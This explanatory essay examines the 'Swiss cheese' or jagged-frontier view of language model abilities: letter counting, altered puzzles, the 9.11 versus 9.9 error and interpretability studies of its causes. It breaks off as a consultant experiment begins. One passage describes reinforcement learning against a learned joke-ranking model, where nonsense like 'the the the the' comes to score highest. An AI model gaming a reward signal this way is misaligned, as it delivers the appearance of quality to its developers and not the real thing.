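# The "Swiss cheese" model of language model capabilities: broad competence with unpredictable holes

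## What the comparison says and where it comes from

In the "Swiss cheese" model, language models such as ChatGPT are strong across many subjects but have holes where they fail at something simple. The comparison comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and later a senior director of AI at Tesla. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a video for a general audience, Karpathy (2025) described models that are extremely good across many disciplines but "fail almost randomly in some unique cases". His example of a hole was the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, which ChatGPT sometimes got wrong even though it could solve Olympiad mathematics problems.

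He therefore advised people to treat the models as tools, use them for inspiration and first drafts, check the output, and stay responsible for whatever they hand in. For arithmetic, he tells the model to write and run a short program, because he trusts the program's result more than the model's "mental arithmetic".

People can follow this advice without knowing where the holes are, which is much of its appeal. But checking everything takes a lot of work. If people could predict where a model is likely to fail, they could check only there, so it matters a lot whether the failures really are random.

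### How a model produces an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The network is in effect a mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Further training turns the model into an assistant.

Before text reaches the model, software cuts it into tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, and replaces each chunk with an ID number. The usual procedure, byte pair encoding, starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, finds two neighbouring symbols that often occur together, gives that pair a new symbol, and repeats. Each round shortens the text but enlarges the vocabulary, which developers accept because long sequences take more computation to process. GPT-4, the OpenAI model whose tokens Karpathy displays, has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. It receives "hello world" as two tokens, but the same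 words in capitals as three: "HEL", "LO" and " WORLD". The ID numbers contain no information about spelling, such as the fact that "hello" (ID 15339) has five letters, so the network has to learn such facts from its training text, if it learns them at all.

A forward pass, which is one run of the network, uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, around 100 in a large modern model by Karpathy's estimate, so each token gets roughly the same small amount of computation however hard the question is.

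Karpathy demonstrates the limit with a shopping problem. Emily buys 23 apples and 177 oranges for $869, the oranges cost $4 each, and the task is to find the price of an apple. When Karpathy demanded only the number, immediately, ChatGPT answered 5. When he let it write out its working, it reached the correct answer, 7, because the oranges come to $708, which leaves $161 for 23 apples. ChatGPT had already solved an easier version, with 3 apples, 2 oranges and a total of $13, without writing out its working, so someone who had tried only that version would have had no warning that it would fail on the harder one.

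Training sets the parameters in three main stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token throughout a huge body of internet text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. FineWeb, the public dataset Karpathy uses as his example, holds about 15 trillion tokens. The resulting model can continue a web page but is not yet an assistant. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to example conversations that show how an assistant should reply. People write these conversations, now with a lot of help from models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that worked more likely. Karpathy compares the three stages to the exposition, worked examples and practice problems in a textbook.

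Practice works best where software can check whether an answer is correct, as in mathematics and much of programming. Training this way is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It has led to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In results the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, the model's responses grew longer as its accuracy rose, and it began to revisit its own steps.

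No such check exists for jokes. Developers can instead train a second network to imitate human rankings of jokes and use its scores, but Karpathy warns that after long training against those scores, nonsense such as "the the the the" can score highest. Developers can therefore push this kind of training much further in some subjects than in others, which is one reason to expect the finished model's abilities to be uneven.

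### From the jagged frontier to the cheese

The idea predates the Swiss cheese comparison. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper about an experiment with management consultants, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues proposed that AI has a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that it does some tasks easily while others that seem about as difficult are beyond its abilities. They added that it fails in ways that are "difficult to predict in advance".

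Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who co-wrote the paper, made the picture more concrete when he announced it in *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing. He asked readers to imagine a fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. Tasks farther from the centre are harder. AI can do everything inside the wall, but the wall is invisible. Mollick wrote that a sonnet and a poem of exactly 50 words might seem equally hard to write, but the AI of the time managed the sonnet and kept missing the word count.

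On 25 July 2024 Karpathy wrote on X that he had come up with the term "jagged intelligence" for models that solve complex mathematics problems yet struggle with "some very dumb problems". His example was whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper. Twenty minutes after that Karpathy agreed that the idea was the same and wondered whether he had come across it before. O'Toole (2026) traces the exchange in *Phrase*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy's term. That seems plausible, though Karpathy's half-joking reply doesn't settle it, and "jagged" is a fairly natural word for such uneven ability.

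The February 2025 video contains both expressions. Its chapter list, available in pau1's *LLM Deep Dive*, has the passage on 9.11 and 9.9 under the heading "jagged intelligence". Karpathy makes the Swiss cheese comparison about an hour later, in his summary. He seems to treat the two expressions as interchangeable.

The two pictures differ slightly. A frontier has an inside and an outside. In Mollick's fortress, a model that can do a hard task in some direction can also do the easier tasks in that direction, because they lie closer to the centre. Someone who tries enough tasks can therefore learn roughly where the wall runs. One Useful Thing recommends doing this by using AI at work until the shape of the wall begins to emerge.

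The Swiss cheese picture doesn't make this assumption. A model can fail at an easy task while doing well on harder tasks all around it, so success on the hard tasks is poor evidence about the easy one. The fortress picture could account for this if comparing decimals lies in a different direction from Olympiad mathematics. But with enough separate directions, the wall becomes too intricate to map, and the two pictures differ little.

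The shared vocabulary also hides a disagreement about whether the failures are random. The consultants' paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, was formally published in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The published version says jaggedness reflects "systematic differences" in how well AI suits different tasks, compared with what people would expect from human abilities. This is in tension with the idea that AI fails "almost randomly". If the differences are systematic, there is a pattern to find, and the failures look random only to people who judge AI by human abilities.

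Safety research has a different Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed in the 1990s to explain accidents in organisations and presented to doctors in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000. In Reason's model, each slice is a layer of defence, such as an alarm or a second signature. Every slice has holes, but a hole in one does little damage as long as the next slice covers it. Harm occurs when the holes line up. In Karpathy's comparison, the language model is a single slice, and one hole is enough to produce a wrong answer. His advice to check the output in effect adds a second slice, which helps only where the person checking doesn't have the same blind spot.

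### Three claims in one

Karpathy's sentence combines claims that need different kinds of evidence.

The comparison's least controversial claim is that competence is broad. Even *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that is sceptical about how companies measure their models, lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad among AI's recent achievements.

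Some of the failures fall on tasks that people find easy. The evidence for this is mostly examples, and the two standard ones are counting the letter r in "strawberry" and deciding whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. An example can show that a particular model had a particular hole at a particular time. It gives little evidence of how common holes are, because people share absurd failures more often than routine correct answers.

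The boldest claim is that nobody can foresee the failures, and "randomly" has two meanings here. It can mean that a model's answers to the same question vary by chance. Karpathy notes that ChatGPT flips between right and wrong on 9.11 when he asks repeatedly, and anyone can measure this by asking a few hundred times. "Randomly" can also mean that nobody can predict which tasks a model will fail. A model could fail one odd task every time, and the failure would still come as a surprise.

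Karpathy's account of where the holes are is more careful than his slogan, because he describes only some of the failures as making no sense even to people who understand the models in depth. He explains spelling failures in terms of tokens, and he predicts, before he runs the test, that the model will succeed if it writes a program instead. So part of the unpredictability may depend on the user, since someone who knows how tokens work can foresee mistakes that surprise everyone else. How large that part is remains an empirical question, and a proper test would need predictions written down in advance, because it is much easier to explain a failure afterwards.

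### Easy for whom?

A hole here is a task that a model fails although people find it easy and the model handles much harder ones. Both "easy" and "harder" are human judgements, and a machine's performance may not follow them. As The Yale Review essay points out, one skill is often a good guide to similar skills in people, but not in AI. Mitchell adds that tests designed for people rely on unstated assumptions, such as that the test-taker hasn't memorised large portions of the internet. Without the human scale, there may be no holes, just tasks that are hard for this kind of system.

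Karpathy himself gives a good argument for this objection elsewhere in the video. He says that people writing example solutions to mathematics problems for training can't tell which solution would be best, because what is easy or hard for a person differs from what is easy or hard for the model. A step that looks trivial to the writer may require too much computation for a single token, and the writer may spell out something that the model could have done in one go. This is part of his case for reinforcement learning, in which the model uses trial and error to find the solutions that work for it.

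The objection seems right, and it makes the failures somewhat less mysterious, but learning afterwards that a task was hard for the model does little to reduce the risk. People decide how far to trust a system by what humans find hard, because that is the scale they have. Nobody double-checks whether a colleague who wins mathematics competitions can compare two decimals, but a model that does well in those competitions may get the comparison wrong, even though the same trust seems reasonable.

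Calling a task "hard for the model" may also just rename the failure. It explains the failure only if we can measure the difficulty before the model gets the answer wrong. We can roughly do this for Emily's shopping, since larger numbers take more computation and the computation per token is nearly fixed. We can also partly do it for spelling, because anyone can look up how a word splits into tokens. Karpathy had no such measure for the comparison of 9.11 and 9.9, and he called that failure a head-scratcher.

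## Counting letters and answering altered puzzles

For a long time the best models answered that "strawberry" contains two r's, when it has three. Karpathy attributes the error to models processing text as tokens rather than letters and being bad at counting. A model with only one of these weaknesses could still fail.

### From the word to the wrong number

Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show that GPT-4's tokenizer splits lower-case "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives each token as an ID number that doesn't show its spelling. To count the r's, it has to have learned that "str" contains one, "aw" none and "berry" two, and then add these up. It has to learn the spelling of each token separately, and even a bracket or a space in front of a word can change the split. The paper lists 16 ways "strawberry" can appear in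 a text, which together use 22 different tokens.

A model that answers immediately has to do all of this in a single forward pass. ChatGPT failed on the price of Emily's apples because of the same limit. If the model first writes the word out letter by letter, it spreads the work over many passes.

To show the counting problem apart from spelling, Karpathy pasted a long row of dots into ChatGPT and asked how many there were. It answered 161, but there were 177. Knowledge of spelling couldn't have helped, since every character was the same. But the example doesn't completely separate the two problems, because the software packs long runs of dots into single tokens, and the correct count still depended on how many dots each token held.

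Counting whole words is a useful comparison with counting letters, because a common word is usually a single token. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked models to count how often one word, or one letter, occurred in a paragraph. They gave each model five attempts and accepted any correct one. On short paragraphs, GPT-4o counted the word correctly every time but the letter only 15% of the time. Tokens are probably part of the reason, but a paragraph also tends to contain many more copies of a letter than of a word.

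Karpathy's remedy for both problems, as for arithmetic, is a short program. The model copies the dots into it, and the computer returns 177. Copying is easy because the model only has to repeat the tokens, whatever they contain, and the program then counts the individual characters exactly. When he asked for every third letter of "Ubiquitous", ChatGPT first answered "Uiuo", but with code it gave the correct "Uqts". Using a program gets the user a correct answer but doesn't make the model better at spelling or counting.

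### How much do tokens explain?

If tokens cause the errors, how a word splits into tokens should help predict which words a model gets wrong. Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested this in *CHARBENCH*, a set of questions about 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. They told seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, to reply with only a number, which ruled out written reasoning.

| Task | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
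|---|---:|---:|
| Count a given letter | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count how many different letters there are | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the first position of a letter | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the last position of a letter | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The strawberry question belongs to the first row, so the most famous failure comes from the easiest of the four tasks.

Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly correct answers correlated with various properties of the word, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. For counting a given letter, the number of tokens hardly mattered, with an average correlation of −0.05. Word length mattered more (−0.21), and the true count mattered most (−0.31), so models did worse when the letter occurred more often. Tokens mattered more for finding a letter's position. For GPT-4o, the best predictor of an error on that task was the length of the token that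 contained the letter, with correlations of about −0.25, possibly because letters are harder to locate within a long token.

This is weaker evidence against the tokenization explanation than it looks. All seven models read tokens, so the comparison is only between words that split into more tokens and words that split into fewer. It would miss any effect that makes letters harder to count in every word.

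Rabe and colleagues ran a better test by changing what the model receives. A network represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. They mixed information about each token's spelling into its embedding, and trained models with and without this change on the same data in the same order. For models of roughly 900 million parameters, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting letters and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. Neither model could reverse a word. So hidden spelling causes some of the errors, but the model still miscounted nearly three times out of four when it was given the spelling. These are very small models, and larger ones may benefit less, but the result fits Karpathy's view that there are two problems.

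Larger models have often learned the spelling anyway. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, asked Gemma2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, to spell 814 single-token English words. It spelled 97.4% of them correctly. Yet when asked whether a particular letter occurs in a word, it often answered yes when the letter was absent. For some letters, these false alarms outnumbered the correct detections by more than ten to one. Such a ratio is easiest to reach with rare letters, because few words contain them, but it is still strange that a model that can spell the words doesn't reliably use that knowledge.

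In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) investigated where models lose the knowledge needed to count letters. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, requiring each to answer in one forward pass. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better. Most Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" for almost every word, while the original Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

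The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the correct count from the numbers inside the network. At the last token of the word, the probe was right more than 80% of the time in most layers, including on words where the model answered wrongly. They also applied the network's output step to its earlier layers, which shows roughly what it would have answered if it had stopped there. In the last two layers, the correct count became less probable and the model's usual answer more probable. Larger models in this range showed the same pattern.

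There are two reasons for caution. A probe can find information that the network never uses. The researchers also measured the late shift only on questions the model got wrong, so some movement towards a wrong answer had to appear somewhere. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that these models fail simply because they lack information about letters.

It also casts some doubt on the 77.3% in CHARBENCH. Short words rarely repeat a letter, so a model that usually answers "1" could score well without counting. This might also explain why accuracy fell as the true count rose.

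In these results, models tend to make more counting errors when a word has repeated letters, and more errors in finding a letter's position when the tokens are long. But the correlations are too weak to predict which individual words a model will get wrong. Testing one model also doesn't help much in predicting another's errors, since Uzan and Pinter found almost no overlap in the letter-counting questions that different models missed.

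### Repaired or covered?

A developer can make a model answer the strawberry question correctly by improving its ability to count letters or by training it on that one answer. Only the first method repairs the hole in the model's abilities. Testing the model on words it hasn't practised shows which method the developer used.

In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) tried to correct GPT-4o's letter counting by fine-tuning it. The original model miscounted the r's in 15.25% of 7,790 test words. After fine-tuning on other words with the correct number of r's, it miscounted them in only 0.74% of the test words, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers.

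Fine-tuning only on r improved the counting of other letters unevenly. Errors fell from 11.77% to 1.60% for m, but only from 12.98% to 12.62% for a. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains. That would explain why it improved so little on a, but not why it improved so much on m.

For the famous question of how many r's are in "strawberry", the evidence points more towards a fix for that question than a general improvement in counting letters. Karpathy said in February 2025 that OpenAI might have "hardcoded" the answer. By November 2025 leading models answered the standard question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues could still get ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini to fail on variants after a few attempts. Gemini miscounted when "strawberry" had an extra r and a stray bracket. Other failures involved made-up or misspelled words. In January 2026 Rabe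 and colleagues collected more answers as evidence that developers had explicitly trained recent models on the question.

Models may not need deliberate training to answer a viral question, because the correct answer spreads across the internet and the next model can learn it in pretraining. Either way, a correct answer to the famous question is now poor evidence that a model can count letters. Rabe and colleagues went looking for variants that models fail, so their results show that holes remained in late 2025, but not how often an ordinary user would have encountered one.

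In the LessWrong essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala is certain that models would master such simple tasks if developers trained them to, but worries that all their other training hasn't already given them the ability.

Written reasoning helps, but how much depends on the model. In the paragraph test by Malek and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 counted letters correctly every time. The researchers drew the paragraphs at random, so o1 can't have relied on one memorised answer, and this looks like a real fix. DeepSeek's R1 also writes out its reasoning, but it scored only 5% on the shorter paragraphs, even with five attempts. A model can even write out correct steps and then give an answer that contradicts them. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B checked each letter of "hello", noted each time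 that it was not an a, and then concluded that the word contains an a.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and models of late 2026 probably make fewer errors. According to *ChatGPT just solved a crossword with no clues* in Tom's Guide, OpenAI's newest model in July 2026 could fill in a crossword without any clues, which requires fitting words together letter by letter. But a model can do this by writing a program or working through many steps, so the result is weak evidence of what the same model would get right in a single forward pass.

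### Familiar puzzles with the difficulty removed

The question about the misspelled "strawberry" resembles a familiar one but has a different answer. Malek and colleagues built a test on this idea by changing 97 well-known logic puzzles, each as little as possible, so that the answers became obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles".

In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

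The 45 chameleons can't all become the same colour. Divided by 3, the three starting numbers leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2, which are all different. Each meeting lowers two of the numbers by 1 and raises the third by 2. Raising a number by 2 has the same effect on its remainder as lowering it by 1, so all three remainders shift together and stay different. But if all the chameleons had the same colour, the numbers would be 45, 0 and 0, and every remainder would be 0.

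The unpuzzle changes the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15. Each purple chameleon can then meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon, so the solution needs no proof about remainders.

o1 answered yes, which is correct, but it got there by adapting the old proof. It checked that the remainders didn't rule out an all-maroon island and concluded that one must be possible. That doesn't follow, because something else could have prevented it. The model never mentioned the simple pairing.

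All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% on the originals to 19.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%. o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, fell less, from 87.6% to 74.2%. Human graders found that GPT-4o had wrongly carried over assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 76 of its 97 answers, and that o1 had done so in 38.

To check whether the models just couldn't do the easy logic, Malek and colleagues took 64 of the unpuzzles and changed the setting while keeping the logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans, 31 for Spurs, 31 for Arsenal and 49 for Chelsea. When fans of two different clubs meet, they switch to the third club. The table gives the scores of five of the nine models on these 64 problems.

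| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models did better on the reworded version than on the one that resembled the famous puzzle. GPT-4o got about 12 more of the 64 problems right, so it could often handle the logic when the wording didn't resemble a familiar puzzle. o3 got only about three more right, which could easily be chance, and on this subset it did no worse on the easy versions than on the originals.

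The control is imperfect because o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the reworded versions, and a model's phrasing may be clearer to other models, although people checked the rewording. The experiment still supports the claim that familiar wording can trigger the familiar solution, and newer models were less prone to this. Malek and colleagues' conclusion that models imitate their training data "rather than performing true reasoning" seems too strong, since the same models solved many of the reworded problems, and people who know a riddle also sometimes answer before they notice the change.

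This makes some holes easier to find. If a question closely resembles a famous one but has a different answer, a model is more likely to get it wrong than other questions of similar difficulty.

### A gap with a known cause

Outsiders have to guess what commercial models were trained on. Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* by training a small model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

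The model is a GPT, the same kind of network that runs ChatGPT, but its vocabulary has only 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each sequence begins with 16 tokens that describe the starting board. The tokens after that name the tiles to move, in order, and a full stop marks the puzzle as solved. Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved them with a conventional algorithm, and trained the model to predict the next token in these solutions.

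He then tested it on 3,000 new random boards. On 2,996 of them, it played the same moves as the algorithm. It solved two of the others with different moves and failed on two. Memorisation can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

Then he gave the model a board one move away from the solution. It made a few wrong moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the board was already solved and it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

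The cause is that Bhatia chose the boards at random, and random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training examples would most likely include none of these boards, which are the easiest for a person to solve.

The failure is surprising because every solution in the training data passes through a board one move from the end, so the model had practised that last move a million times. But it had always reached that board after a long series of moves and had never started from it. The skill it learned depended on how it got to the board, much as the models in the UNPUZZLES test could do the logic in one wording but not in another.

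Bhatia's model is far simpler than a chatbot. It learned one game purely by imitation, whereas chatbots train on a vast range of text and then practise by trial and error, which should fill many gaps of this kind. We can't tell from this example how many of chatbots' holes have the same cause, but it does show that a hole can look absurd and still be predictable. Anyone who knew how Bhatia had chosen the boards could have worked out in advance where to look, while someone who saw only the 2,996 perfect games would have had no reason to try the easiest board.

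## Comparing 9.11 with 9.9

Bhatia could trace his model's failure to the boards he had trained it on. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that for ChatGPT, so researchers have looked for the cause of its best-known arithmetic mistake inside open models, which anyone can inspect.

9.9 is larger than 9.11 because it equals 9.90. When Karpathy asked ChatGPT which was bigger, it answered 9.11, justified this, and then reversed itself by the end of the reply. On the next attempt it made the same mistake and never corrected it. On other attempts it got the answer right.

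The answers vary because the system draws each token at random. Karpathy shows the same effect by asking Falcon 7B, an older model, about Orson Kovacs, a person he had made up. In three attempts, the model identified Kovacs as a science fiction writer, a character in a 1950s TV show and a former baseball player. In the reply where ChatGPT reversed itself, it had said which number was larger before writing any working. Steps written after an answer often only justify it, but here they seem to have led the model to the correct one.

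None of this explains why the first guess tends to be 9.11. Karpathy said that a team of researchers, whose paper he hadn't read, had told him the question activates neurons usually associated with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:9. He still described the failure as not fully understood.

### Switching off the Bible neurons

The explanation matches work by Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems. In *Monitor*, an October 2024 write-up, Meng, Huang and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Their example was 9.8 and 9.11, a pair that can cause the same mistake.

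The model got 55% of 1,280 comparisons right, hardly better than guessing. But it got 100% right when both decimals had one digit, so it must have scored below 55% on the rest.

The researchers then tried ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. Switching off 500 neurons linked to Bible verses raised accuracy to 76%, eliminating nearly half of the errors. Switching off random sets of neurons left accuracy at 54 to 57%. That is essentially no effect, because chance alone can easily move the score by a point or two with this many questions. Switching off the best combined set of neurons raised accuracy to 79% according to the write-up's table and 77% according to its text.

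This is good evidence that these neurons contribute to the mistake, but weaker evidence that the model is treating the numbers as Bible verses. Transluce warns that its choice of neurons may be overfitted to these comparisons and work less well on others. It also warns that one neuron can have several roles, so switching off a "Bible" neuron also removes its other effects.

The labels are uncertain too. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how Transluce used a language model to write a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version trained as an assistant. The descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. But a neuron that responds to any two numbers with punctuation between them would respond to many Bible references, and could easily get a biblical label.

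Transluce also acknowledges that the neurons may simply distract the model. The random sets don't rule this out, because most neurons are barely active on any one question, so switching them off removes little. A better control would switch off equally active neurons related to a different subject. A commenter on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' post on LessWrong, tried something similar after Llama answered that "berry" contains no r's. The commenter found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is short for rupees, and suppressed them. Llama then correctly counted two. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that suppressing neurons can correct an answer even when the model hasn't mistaken the question for one about the neurons' subject.

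### Different readings, the same wrong answer

As with Bible verses, version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and the date 9.11 is later than 9.9 whether the month or the day comes first. A model that compares only the tokens after the decimal point will also choose 9.11, because 11 is more than 9. Researchers therefore can't tell these explanations apart by asking only about 9.11 and 9.9, but they could with other questions.

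| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Chapter and verse | Fewer errors on pairs such as 9.85 and 9.9, because very few chapters have 85 verses |
| Dates | Few errors when the number after the point is above 31 |
| Software versions | More errors when the conversation is about software |
| Comparing the tokens 11 and 9 | Errors in any context, but fewer in models that read each digit as a separate token |
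| General distraction | Fewer errors after switching off active neurons for any unrelated subject |

All of these explanations except general distraction predict errors when the decimal with fewer digits is the larger number. They predict correct answers for 9.1 and 9.11, where the wrong method happens to work, and for pairs with one digit each after the decimal point. Llama's perfect score on those one-digit pairs fits this. Distraction alone doesn't explain that score so well, since 9.7 and 9.8 look just as much like Bible verses, although distraction might only matter on harder comparisons. More than one explanation can be true, because a network can combine several bad cues.

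Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey of how models handle numbers, favours the token explanation. Tokenizers often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". On this account, the model then compares the last tokens. This is probably part of the truth, but Transluce's ablation removed nearly half of the errors without changing the tokens, so the tokens can't fully determine the answer.

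### When the format changes the answer

The wording around the numbers may also matter. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (August 2025), Sandoval asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model was wrong every time when the prompt labeled the question "Q:" and the answer "A:", but right every time when the prompt was a plain question ending in "Answer:". In the chat format, which most people would use, it was wrong in at least 95% of runs.

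Sandoval then looked for the cause in the attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Sandoval recorded the output of the heads in layer 10 while the model answered in the plain format, then inserted it while the model answered in the question-and-answer format, which corrected the answer. Doing the reverse made the model fail in the plain format. The same method didn't work in layer 9 or 11, and replacing the output of a whole layer produced gibberish.

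Sandoval reports that not all 32 heads were necessary. Any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10 were enough to repair the answer, but seven never were, and the odd-numbered heads did not help in any combination. This is very surprising because heads are numbered arbitrarily. Reordering them along with their weights would not change the network's output, so there is no obvious reason for even and odd heads to function differently.

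Transplants in both directions are a better test of cause than watching which parts are active, but the evidence is much weaker than 1,000 trials suggest. Sandoval set the model always to choose its most probable token, so repeating a question runs practically the same computation again. The study tried only five pairs of numbers. The mistake appeared in two, and the transplant repaired one of those, although the paper reports success on 80% of pairs. An appendix also lists the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the format that works, which contradicts the main result. The broader claim that format matters is easier to believe, but someone needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the split between even and odd heads.

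The model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 3.4 with 3.25, and 7.85 with 7.9 in both formats, though a model that compared only the tokens after the point would have got all three wrong. The two failures, 9.8 with 9.11 and 10.9 with 10.11, both have 11 after the point, but five pairs are too few to tell whether that is a coincidence.

Sandoval also gives error rates for other models, including 80% or more for two of Google's Gemma models before their training as assistants. Gemma reads each digit as a separate token, so it has no "11" token to compare with "9", and a high error rate would count against the token explanation. But Sandoval reports running each model ten times, which can't produce rates such as 85% and 95%.

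In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied wrong plus and minus signs in longer calculations and found no single attention head that accounted for them. Although the task is different, this is another reason not to expect a single faulty part when models compare 9.11 with 9.9.

### The right comparison inside a wrong answer

A model might get such questions wrong because it doesn't internally represent how large the numbers are. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested this in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* by asking models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got between 50% and 70% of the comparisons right.

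The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers like those Datta and colleagues used for letter counts, to identify the larger number from each model's internal state. The probes were right 93% to 99% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Sandoval's study, the probe was right 95% of the time, compared with 55% for the model's own answers.

The internal states also contain an estimate of each number's size, so the probe might be comparing the two estimates itself, even if the model never does. But these estimates were too rough to separate numbers that were close together, and in four of the seven models the probe did much better on such pairs than the estimates did. Those four models probably do compare the numbers internally. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models use the result.

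Fine-tuning on such comparisons raised Llama's accuracy from 55% to 96%. Adding the probe's errors to the training signal raised the seven models' average accuracy from 92% to 95%, but slightly lowered Llama's.

These results apply only indirectly to 9.11 and 9.9, because the models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, as with 570 and 580. Still, they fit what Transluce found, since in both cases the model seems to contain better information than its answer reflects. Switching off neurons can't teach a model anything about decimals, so if accuracy rises by 21 points, much of the ability to compare them must already have been there.

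### Random answers, regular error rates

Karpathy's phrase "almost randomly" describes the individual answers well. But the error rate over many answers can still be quite predictable, just as an insurer can't say which house will burn down but knows roughly how many will.

Llama made no errors on pairs with one digit each but many on the others. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 94% of the mixed-notation questions right and failed most often when the numbers were close together. In the tests by Yuchi and colleagues, Llama-2 and Mistral scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing, but they almost always chose the second number, whatever the numbers were.

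Ni concludes that failures with numbers "are not random; they are systematic and structural". For this kind of question that seems mostly right, though the pattern doesn't predict every failure. Someone who knows about the trap can list pairs likely to cause errors, such as 6.13 and 6.7, without testing the model. But people learned about the trap from the failures, and they couldn't have used it to predict that "Q:" and "A:" might change the answer, or that Llama might compare 8.7 and 8.12 correctly.

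### Newer models

Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, which were leading models earlier in 2026, on a range of tasks with numbers. One measure was how long the numbers could get before a model's accuracy fell below 90%. When comparing decimals, Claude stayed above that threshold for much longer numbers than the other two did, while GPT-5.4 was strong on whole numbers and Gemini on counting digits. Ni attributes these differences to the models' tokenizers, which is plausible, though the models also differ in their training and in many other ways.

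Extra written reasoning helped calculation more than comparison. On numbers of unusual length, Gemini's high reasoning setting raised accuracy by about 29 percentage points on arithmetic and work with digits, but by only 9 points on a group of tasks that included comparing numbers and converting between formats. The high setting used about 21 times as many tokens per question across all the tasks. Ni attributes the difference in accuracy gains to the fact that writing out steps helps a model calculate but can't change how it receives the number.

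Long decimals are a different challenge from 9.11 and 9.9, where the numbers are short and the difficulty comes from their unequal length. The strongest models of late 2026 probably get the original question right almost every time, but as with "strawberry", that would be weak evidence that the hole has closed. A better test would use new pairs in which the shorter decimal is larger, and ask about each pair many times in several formats.

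## The jagged frontier at work and what it means for reliability

A language model's mistakes in professional work are harder to spot than a miscount of the r's in "strawberry," which anyone can check. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how much this difficulty affects skilled people in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group.

### An experiment with consultants

About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 smaller tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well from simple instructions.

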